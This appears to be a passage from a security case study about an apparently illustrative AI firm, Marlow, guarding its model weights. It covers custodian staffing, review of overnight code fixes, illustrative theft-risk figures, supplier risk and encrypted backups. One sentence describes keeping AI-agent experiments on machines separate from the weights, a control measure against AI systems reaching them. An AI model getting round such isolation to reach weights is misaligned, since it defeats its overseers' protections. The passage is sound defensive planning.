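The twenty-five suppliers in the last row are firms such as caterers and travel agents. Together with the fifteen above, they make up the forty.

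Keeping two custodians in the building day and night takes at least nine people, if each works five eight-hour shifts a week. With nine, the building stays staffed even if a government order cuts off the London office overnight. The separate machines for AI agents follow the approach of Thiergart and colleagues, who keep experiments run by AI models off the machines that hold the weights.

When a training run fails at night in California, an engineer in London writes a fix and sends it to the two custodians on duty. The custodians have to understand the code well enough to reject a bad fix, which Microsoft's digital escorts often could not do. Marlow therefore hires engineers as custodians and pays them accordingly.

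Illustrative figures show where Marlow should spend next. Suppose the yearly chance of theft before the change was 3 percent at each research office, 1 percent at Ashby and 5 percent at Fenwick. The total for the newest model would be 11.5 percent. After the change, suppose Ashby's building still has a 1 percent risk, each research office's connection adds 0.1 percent, and each of the two software suppliers adds 0.2 percent. The total would be 1.6 percent, most of it from Ashby's building.

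Most of the remaining risk is at Ashby's building, and the two software suppliers account for more of the risk than the two research offices do. Marlow would gain more from adding a second, independent layer of defence at Ashby and inspecting those suppliers' updates more closely than from sending longer questionnaires to the other thirty-eight suppliers.

In return, Marlow accepts that a fire at Ashby's building would stop its training and leave customers with the previous model. It keeps an encrypted backup of the newest weights in another building and the key somewhere else, so a fire would delay its work without destroying the model.
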